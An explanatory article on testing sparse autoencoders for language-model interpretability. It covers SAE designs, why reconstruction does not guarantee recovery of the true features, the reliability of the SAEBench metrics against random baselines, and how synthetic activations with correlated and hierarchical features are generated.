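# Testing sparse autoencoders on synthetic features, one kind of structure at a time

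## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its answers are hard to check

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can interpret. SAEs are widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone. Nobody has a list of the parts that a language model really uses, so an SAE's output can't be checked against the right answer. Synthetic tests avoid this problem by using parts that the experimenter invents. The experimenter mixes them into artificial activity by a chosen rule, trains an SAE on the mixture and compares its output with the original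 parts.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers called the activation vector. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). An entry often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

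Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single entry. A feature is a property that the activations encode, such as "this text is in Arabic script". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

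A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for far more that are almost perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. If each feature is present on only a few inputs, a network can use this room to store more features than it has dimensions, at the price of some overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition. Its simplest picture has three features in a plane. When the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

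```
  feature 2
 (-0.5, 0.87)
        \
         \
          o---------- feature 1
         /             (1, 0)
        /
  feature 3
 (-0.5, -0.87)
```

The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the triangle, every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. A detector that points along feature 2 therefore reads −0.5 when feature 1 fires alone with strength 1. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The triangle is an extreme case. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) puts 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages only about 0.15.

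### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It has a layer of hidden units, called latents, which usually outnumber the dimensions of the activation. The encoder computes the latents $f$ from the activation $a$, and the decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{a}$ from the latents:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

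The matrices $W$ and the biases $b$ are what training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ sets many latents to zero; the simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, and if the SAE has succeeded, that column points along a true feature. Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

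$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \, \mathcal{S}(f)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, with a weight $\lambda$ that the experimenter picks. In the original version, $\mathcal{S}$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions, without making the SAE any sparser.

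Suppose an SAE has already found the triangle. Its encoder and decoder both use the three feature directions, its biases are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Feature 1 fires alone with strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the two negative values, which are pure interference, and leaves latents of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The error is zero, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

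Even this perfect answer does not minimise the loss. An encoder bias of −0.05 would lower the first latent to 1.95, which would increase the error by 0.0025 but reduce the penalty by 0.005. The L1 penalty shrinks every positive activation towards zero in this way, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives this as one reason to drop it.

If feature 2 also fires, with strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Interference from feature 1 exactly cancels feature 2, so the second latent outputs 0, the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) and the squared error is 0.75. A different encoder could recover both strengths correctly, but with only three latents it would then give feature 1 half its true strength when feature 1 fires at 2 and feature 3 at 1. How much such errors matter depends on how often features fire together, which is a property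 of the data, not the SAE.

Most later designs keep the decoder and change how the SAE chooses its active latents:

- An L1 SAE uses ReLU and the penalty above, so the number of active latents depends indirectly on $\lambda$.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the rule for image data.
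- A BatchTopK SAE, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another; after training, a fixed threshold takes over.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and passes larger values unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it by penalising L0, the number of active latents, directly.
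- A Matryoshka SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), contains nested smaller SAEs, each of which must reconstruct the input from only the first so many latents.
- A Matching Pursuit SAE, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), picks latents one after another, each time choosing the one that best fits what the earlier choices left unexplained.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

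The worked example started with the right directions. An autoencoder has to learn them during training, and no term in the loss measures whether it has learned the right ones.

An SAE with four latents that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct any point in the plane without error, yet only one of its directions matches a feature of the triangle, and that by accident. The sparsity penalty counts against this SAE. When feature 2 fires alone with strength 1, the SAE needs two latents, at 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37, while a single latent along the feature's true direction would only need to be 1.

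But sparsity can also favour a wrong answer. Suppose that features 1 and 2 only ever fire together, at strengths 2 and 1. The true description has an L1 norm of 3. A single latent pointing along the combined activation, at (0.89, 0.45), reconstructs it exactly with an L1 norm of only 2.24. The loss is therefore lower when one latent merges the two features, but that latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with feature 2, which has no latent of its own. The problem is not limited to the L1 penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

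Mathematicians knew this problem as non-identifiability long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Many dictionaries of directions, each with its own coefficients, can produce the same data. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews the conditions that rule this out. One condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2m$, no two different combinations of at most $m$ directions give the same data point. The triangle has a spark of 3, because any two of its directions are independent but all three together are not, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. With two active, the point (1.5, 0.87) is both twice feature 1 plus feature 2, and feature 1 minus feature 3. An SAE with ReLU can exclude the second reading only because its latents cannot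 be negative. The guarantee also assumes that the correct dictionary is already known, and recovering the dictionary takes stronger assumptions.

Experiments with known features show that how well an SAE reconstructs its inputs can differ greatly from how well it recovers the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovery as a separate endpoint from reconstruction, and report a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 true features. A feature counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features with $k$ at 20 but 23.4% with $k$ at 50, although a larger $k$ lets the SAE use more latents to reconstruct each input.

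That comparison is impossible on a language model, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions start at random and can move only slightly during training. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations inside the language model, the barely adjusted versions preserved its predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. Preserving the model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model actually uses.

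Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the learned directions recurred across seeds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues more generally that if repeated runs disagree, they cannot all be recovering one ground truth. A milder explanation is that the model may have many more features than the SAE has latents, so two runs could each find a different but genuine subset. We cannot tell from the language-model data which explanation is right. Agreement between runs would not show that the learned features are genuine either, since two SAEs can make the same mistake, as the merged latent above suggests they would.

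### From dictionary learning to toy tests

Writing data as sparse sums of unknown directions is called sparse dictionary learning, and it predates the SAE. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Olshausen and Field with introducing the unsupervised learning of sparse representations in 1996. The field also supplied a standard way to generate artificial data, the Bernoulli-Gaussian model. For each sample, a weighted coin flip determines whether each direction is present, and a draw from a bell curve determines how strongly.

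Elhage and colleagues brought artificial features into the study of neural networks to learn how a network stores features, rather than how to extract them. Nobody knows the features of a real network, so they made their own. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress these values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all were usually present. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The arrangement also changed when sets of features always fired together, or when only one feature in a set could fire at a time. They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to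 generalize to real networks".

Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, then tested recovery and described the results in an interim report. They generated artificial 256-dimensional activations from 512 random feature directions, made some features more frequent than others, added correlations, and trained a plain L1 SAE on the result. When the L1 coefficient was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. Below that range, it reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly, as they had feared it might.

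They next trained SAEs on a six-layer language model. They had no true features to compare against, so they looked for signs that had marked success on the toy data, such as dead latents, which stop firing once the SAE has more latents than it needs. They did not find these signs. Even the largest SAEs had no dead latents, and SAEs of different sizes learned quite different directions. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected too little training. The report offers other explanations, several of which concern the toy data: too few features per dimension, too little variation in how often features fire, correlations unlike the real ones, or real features that spread over a range of directions.

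Even so, the toy result started a line of work. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as an empirical reason to expect an L1 penalty to recover true features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of success on a transformer and found none. They say toy models with known ground truth were crucial to their early progress.

### What a synthetic test can vary

Conjecture's list of suspects amounts to a list of ways in which artificial data can differ from real data. Most of them belong to the feature distribution, the rule that decides which features fire, how often, how strongly and together with which others. The rest belong to the geometry of the features, meaning the directions or shapes that they occupy. A structure, in the sense used from here on, is any one property of either kind that an experimenter can change while holding the others fixed:

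- overlap: how many features share the available dimensions, and how close their directions lie;
- correlation: some features tend to fire together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals;
- hierarchy: a specific feature fires only if a general one does, so that "golden retriever" requires "dog";
- mutual exclusion: at most one feature of a group can fire, since a single animal is not both a dog and a bird;
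- frequency: a few features fire constantly and many fire rarely;
- strength: features differ in how strongly they fire, and in how much that varies from sample to sample;
- constant offset: every activation contains the same fixed vector, whichever features fire;
- shape: a feature occupies a curve, a surface or a larger subspace, where the linear picture would give it one direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso complain that much of the earlier work used fewer than ten independent features, or a set-up built for a single paper, which left no common basis for comparing SAE designs. Their generator handles more than 16,000 features and lets the experimenter turn correlation and hierarchy on or off separately.

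## Deciding between real activations and synthetic features

A researcher with a new SAE design can train it on a language model's activations or on synthetic ones. With a language model's activations, the researcher can score the SAE only with proxy metrics, which should rise when an SAE has found real features. The choice depends largely on how trustworthy these metrics are.

### What SAEBench measures

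Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight metrics into *SAEBench*, the standard suite of proxies. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on two small open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

The oldest of the eight is a reconstruction score called loss recovered. The experimenter replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. If $H$ is the prediction loss, the score is

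$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with reconstructions and $H_0$ the loss with all activations set to zero. Losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0 would give 7.6/8, or 0.95. A high score shows only that the reconstruction keeps what the model needs: as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything with one active latent per input and explain nothing.

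Automated interpretation tests whether a person could label the latents. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts make the latent fire. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. Ten of the 14 texts are random, and a sparse latent rarely fires on random text, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71. A latent can also be easy to describe without matching anything used by the model the autoencoder was trained on.

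Sparse probing starts with a concept that has labelled texts, such as "this text is in French". The experimenter picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means that a single latent detects the concept fairly well. The original test uses five datasets. A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully.

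In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the experimenter first trains a biased classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it can rely on gender as easily as on profession. The experimenter then sets the $N$ latents most closely tied to gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy divided by the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on profession directly. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, rises to 75% with the latents zeroed, and the classifier trained on profession gets 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. It uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one class, and measures how much more accuracy that class's classifier loses than the others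 do.

RAVEL tests causal editing by changing the language model's behaviour. The experimenter copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and feeds the result back into the model. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The disentanglement score averages how well the edit succeeds and how well everything else is preserved.

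An unlearning test sets latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values and checks that the model loses that knowledge and little else. Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing test sets to be usable. The eighth metric measures absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead.

Except for the reconstruction and interpretation scores, all of these require already labelled concepts, so they cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. They also rank SAE designs differently from reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

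Some benchmarks on real activations also do not test an SAE's decoder directions, which are usually the first thing to check in a synthetic test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) took an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every latent fired exactly as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857), and the sae-probes and automated interpretation scores did not change at all. These three tests depend only on when latents fire, so an SAE could pass them even if all its decoder directions were wrong. SCR and RAVEL do depend on the decoder, and their scores fell from 0.208 to about zero and from 0.697 to 0.290, respectively.

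### How noisy the scores are

Chanin is one of SAEBench's authors, which gives the audit's harsh criticism of the suite some weight. The audit's simplest experiment scored the same SAE five times. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma models. Only the random seed of the evaluation changed, so any spread in the scores was noise from the metric.

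The table below gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores that a single run of each could establish with 95% confidence. That difference is 3.93 times the standard deviation, a large multiple because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

| Test | Mean score | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
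|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
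| RAVEL, success of the edit alone | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

TPP does worst. With ten latents removed, the setting Chanin treats as standard, its mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010. By the same rule, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, more than the mean score itself. These thresholds are rough because the noise varied by up to a factor of two across the four SAEs Chanin tried. They also cover only the noise from scoring the same SAE repeatedly, and retraining the SAE adds more.

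A score with little noise can still rank SAEs wrongly. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at checkpoints during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued. With ten removed, TPP rose, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Taken literally, these falling scores rate a barely trained SAE above a fully trained one, which Chanin calls clearly incorrect. That seems likely but is not quite proven, because training might really spread a concept over more latents even as reconstruction improves. Only a test with known features can show whether the scores are wrong, and when Chanin ran both tests on synthetic data, neither measured SAE quality reliably.

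Those four SAEs were deliberately very different, but most research compares similar ones, such as the same design with one setting changed. To test this harder case, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step sampled, from one to four, and trained each variant from three seeds. Chanin then computed 34 scores (many of them the same test at different settings) and split the variance of each into parts due to the variant, the training seed and fluctuation between checkpoints. If the scores were pure noise, the variant's share of the variance would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand times.

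Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four were basic measures that test no concept: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity of input and reconstruction, and the share of latents that are alive. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On every seed, one nested size per step did better than two on the four basic measures, but worse on sae-probes with five latents.

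The 27 failures could mean that the metrics are too coarse or that the four variants are equally good at what those metrics measure. On a language model, nobody can tell which. The result does establish that training each variant once and scoring it with most of SAEBench will rank one variant first whether or not it is better than the others.

The audit also changes how to interpret the success of Matryoshka SAEs, because two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using at all. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40% over other designs on SCR and absorption. These are too large to be reseed noise, so the designs do differ in some way, but it is unclear whether SCR measures the quality that people want from an SAE. The SCR advantage also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and gender less well.

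### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

A score of 0.72 means little until one knows what an SAE would get without learning good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supplies such comparisons on real activations, with three ways of preventing an SAE from learning fully:

- Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
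- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's directions are random and fixed, so that training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The experiments used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. On the main metrics, partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL.

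These pairs don't all come from the same baseline, however. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average, are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
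| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the editing figure of 0.73 comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse at probing. No baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. Across all models, layers and designs in the detailed results, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing, and all 30 on explained variance. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

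The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that the chance of any allowed direction coinciding with a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$, which rules out an exact match, but a partial match may be enough to edit a fact. When the limit was tightened to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31, causal editing dropped to 0.681.

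"Nearly matched" overstates how well the baselines did, but they still got most of the score, even though they could not have learned the right directions exactly and, in the frozen versions, could not change them at all. Size probably helps, because among more than 70,000 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Similarly, in Chanin's experiments, an SAE with random weights, adjusted only to have the right number of active latents, scored 0.744 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained one. The random SAE's interpretation score was 0.694, close to what a judge would get by always answering "no".

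As a different control, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs did much worse than those from the trained model on sparse probing and SCR, as one would hope, but only slightly worse on automated interpretation, and they did better on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because the classifiers on the random model start from lower accuracy and TPP measures only changes in accuracy.

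Anyone who tests on real activations should report both the raw score and its gap to a random baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new design, and reading each metric separately.

### Networks whose features are partly known

A middle option between using a language model and inventing features is to use a real network for which researchers already know some of what a sparse autoencoder should find. Karvonen and colleagues describe two kinds of test that use such networks.

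The first approach uses networks trained on games such as chess and Othello. The rules determine the state of the board after every move, so an experimenter can automatically label each activation with facts like "there is a knight on F3", without error, and then check whether any latent tracks them. The network has learned its own way to store the board, which makes this more realistic than artificial data. But the labels don't identify which directions encode these facts, or whether the network encodes them one by one. The network may also use features that no board description contains, such as a plan of attack, and a latent for one of those would look like a failure. The metrics depend on board states, so they do not carry over to language models.

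The alternative is to build a supervised dictionary, a set of directions that an experimenter derives from labels instead of training an SAE to find them. Makelov and colleagues did this in 2024 for one task in GPT-2 small, an early open language model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had worked out much of how the model does this, so Makelov and colleagues could list the properties of the sentence that mattered, find a direction for each, and use these directions as a standard for SAEs. This requires detailed knowledge that exists for very few tasks. SAGE, a method published by Venhoff and colleagues in the same year, automates the search for the relevant parts of the model, but the dictionaries it computes are still only an approximate ground truth.

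SAEBench's absorption metric applies the same idea on a small scale. For each letter of the alphabet, the experimenter trains a classifier to recognise tokens that start with it and treats the classifier's direction as the true feature. Sparse probing identifies the main latents for the letter. On each token, let $M$ be what these main latents contribute along the true direction and $A$ what other latents contribute. Where the main latents fall short of the full feature, the absorption score is $A/(A+M)$. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 3 on the token "snake" and a latent for snakes contributes 1, the score is 0.25. The score measures one specific failure on a real model, which few proxies do. It relies on the classifier having found the direction that the model uses, and first letters may not be typical of features in general.

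### The lower-bound argument

Synthetic tests remove these doubts about the ground truth, but their results may not carry over to language models, since no language model produced the data. The usual defence is that if the synthetic data is easier than a language model's activations in every respect that matters, an SAE's error on it is a lower bound on the error to expect on those activations. Under that assumption, a design that fails on the synthetic data will also fail on the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes this argument after most of its SAEs failed to recover independent synthetic features, saying that "a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty".

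The weak point is the assumption that artificial data is easier in every respect, since it can be easier in one way and harder in another. The features in that experiment were independent, which made the task easier, but there were 3,200 of them in 100 dimensions, and nobody knows whether a language model is that crowded. Their directions were also random, whereas the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained arranged their features in regular patterns. Real features might likewise interfere less than random ones do. An SAE could therefore fail such a test because of crowding that doesn't occur in real activations.

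The argument applies to one structure at a time. A failure counts against the design provided that the structure being tested is no more severe than in the language model, everything else is as easy as possible, and the experimenter has ruled out mundane causes such as too little training. The severity in the language model is usually itself an estimate, so the bound depends on how accurate that estimate is.

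Success on synthetic features doesn't bound how well an SAE will do on real activations. TopK SAEs recovered nearly every feature in the simplest synthetic setting, yet on Gemma-2-2B the partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well on the proxies as the fully trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that TopK's synthetic success was an artefact of the simple set-up, but the paper's results don't establish this. If the proxies can't certify that an SAE has found the right features, they also can't show that it has missed them. Whether TopK finds the right features in the language model remains open.

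### Matching the test to the question

One reason to start with synthetic data is that it takes much less computing time. Chanin needed about 12 hours on one H100 GPU to train an SAE on 1.5 billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations, and 20 to 30 minutes to train one on synthetic data. Scoring the language-model SAEs at all their checkpoints took another 500 to 650 hours. But a synthetic test cannot replace trying the SAE on its intended task, and several questions can be answered without known features.

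| Question | Suitable test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reconstruction keep what the language model needs? | Loss recovered, on real activations | A good score does not show that the latents are meaningful |
| Can a few latents detect a concept for which labels exist? | sae-probes, next to a random SAE | The score ignores the decoder directions |
| Can an edit change one fact and leave others alone? | RAVEL, next to the frozen baselines | SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B |
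| Which of two very different designs suits a language model better? | Several SAEBench metrics at several levels of sparsity, without SCR and TPP | The metrics may disagree, and no single total settles it |
| Does a small change to a design help? | Several training seeds on real activations, plus a synthetic test | Most proxies cannot separate similar SAEs |
| Does the SAE find the variables of one well-understood task? | A board-game network or a supervised dictionary | The known variables may not be the ones that the network uses |
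| Do the decoder directions match the true features? | Synthetic features | The answer covers only the data generated |
| Which structure in the data causes a failure? | Synthetic features, with one structure varied at a time | The failure bears on a language model only if the structure is at least as severe there |

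## Generating activations from known features

Varying one structure at a time requires a generator with a separate setting for each structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published the fullest example, which adds correlation, hierarchy and mutual exclusion to the Bernoulli-Gaussian model. Their code is in SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. Simpler generators leave out some of the steps but keep the same order. Both kinds fix the feature directions once, then for each sample decide which features fire and how strongly, and add up the scaled directions.

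### From random directions to an activation

Suppose there are $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. For each feature, the generator draws a vector $u_i$ of $D$ independent values from a standard normal distribution and divides it by its length:

$$d_i = \frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|_2}$$

Every direction is equally likely under this rule, so a few pairs lie closer together than the rest by chance. An optional step pushes them apart by gradient descent on

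$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (\|d_i\|^2 - 1)^2$$

where the first term penalises overlap and the second keeps the lengths near 1. After this step the directions never change.

Each feature also has a firing rate $p_i$, the share of samples in which it should be present. For independent features, a weighted coin flip per feature is enough. For correlated ones, the generator uses a Gaussian copula, a standard way to make yes-or-no events depend on each other without altering how often each one happens. It draws one vector $g$ per sample from a normal distribution with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and a feature fires if its entry exceeds a threshold:

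$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > \tau_i], \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A rate of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.84, because a standard normal value exceeds 0.84 a fifth of the time. A rate of 0.04 gives a threshold of 1.75. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are positively correlated, features 1 and 2 will often fire together. Each entry is still standard normal on its own, so both features keep their rates, as a test of correlation requires.

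A feature that fires gets a strength, or coefficient, which the generator draws from a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation and passes through ReLU:

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Other generators set a minimum strength so that no active feature is too faint to detect. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a constant to a draw from an exponential distribution. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the absolute value of a standard normal draw and adds 0.5.

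The hierarchy comes next. It consists of trees in which each node is a feature, and the generator works down from the roots, applying up to three rules:

1. Parent gating sets a child's coefficient to zero if its parent is silent. A parent silenced in this way silences its own children too.
2. Mutual exclusion picks one child at random if several siblings are active, and sets the others to zero.
3. Parent scaling multiplies the surviving child's coefficient by $c_{\text{parent}} / \bar{\mu}_{\text{parent}}$, the parent's strength on this sample relative to its mean strength.

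The last rule makes "golden retriever" fire more strongly when "dog" does. Because the ratio averages 1, the child's mean strength stays about the same, but its individual strengths vary more.

The activation is the weighted sum of the directions, plus a constant offset $b$ called the bias:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

For example, suppose a "dog" feature has four mutually exclusive breeds as children. The generator samples all five features at a rate of 0.2, so each has a threshold of 0.84. In one sample, the Gaussian entries are 1.10 for "dog", 0.90 for "poodle", 0.95 for "husky" and less than 0.84 for the other two breeds. The first three features fire, with strengths of 5.5, 4.2 and 4.6. "Dog" is active, so gating removes nothing. Exclusion then keeps one of the two active breeds at random, here "poodle", and sets "husky" to zero. If the mean strength of "dog" is 5.0, scaling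 multiplies the poodle coefficient by 1.1, and the activation is 5.5 times the dog direction plus 4.62 times the poodle direction plus the bias. The experimenter records the final coefficients as the ground truth, because those from before the hierarchy step include "husky", which is not in the activation.

### Correlating thousands of features cheaply

A correlation matrix for 16,384 features has about 268 million entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid storing it by building the correlations from a small number of shared causes:

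$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \text{diag}(\delta), \qquad g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta$$

The matrix $F$ has one row per feature and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. For each sample, the generator draws $r$ shared normal values, $\epsilon$, and one private value per feature, $\eta$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Two features with similar rows in $F$ respond similarly to the shared values, so they rise and fall together. With $r = 25$, $F$ has about 410,000 entries, about 650 times fewer than the full matrix, and the number of multiplications per sample drops by a similar factor.

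The entries of $F$ are random normal values multiplied by a correlation scale $s$. The private variance is what remains after the shared part, $\delta_i = 1 - \sum_j F_{ij}^2$, so every $g_i$ has a variance of 1 and the thresholds still give the right rates. If any $\delta_i$ would fall below 0.01, the generator shrinks all of $F$ until none does, which limits how strong the correlations can get. By these formulas, with rank 25 and 16,384 features, shrinking starts at a scale of around 0.13, and raising the scale further has no effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso sweep the scale from 0 to 0.25, so roughly the upper half of their sweep should have tested the same correlation strength.

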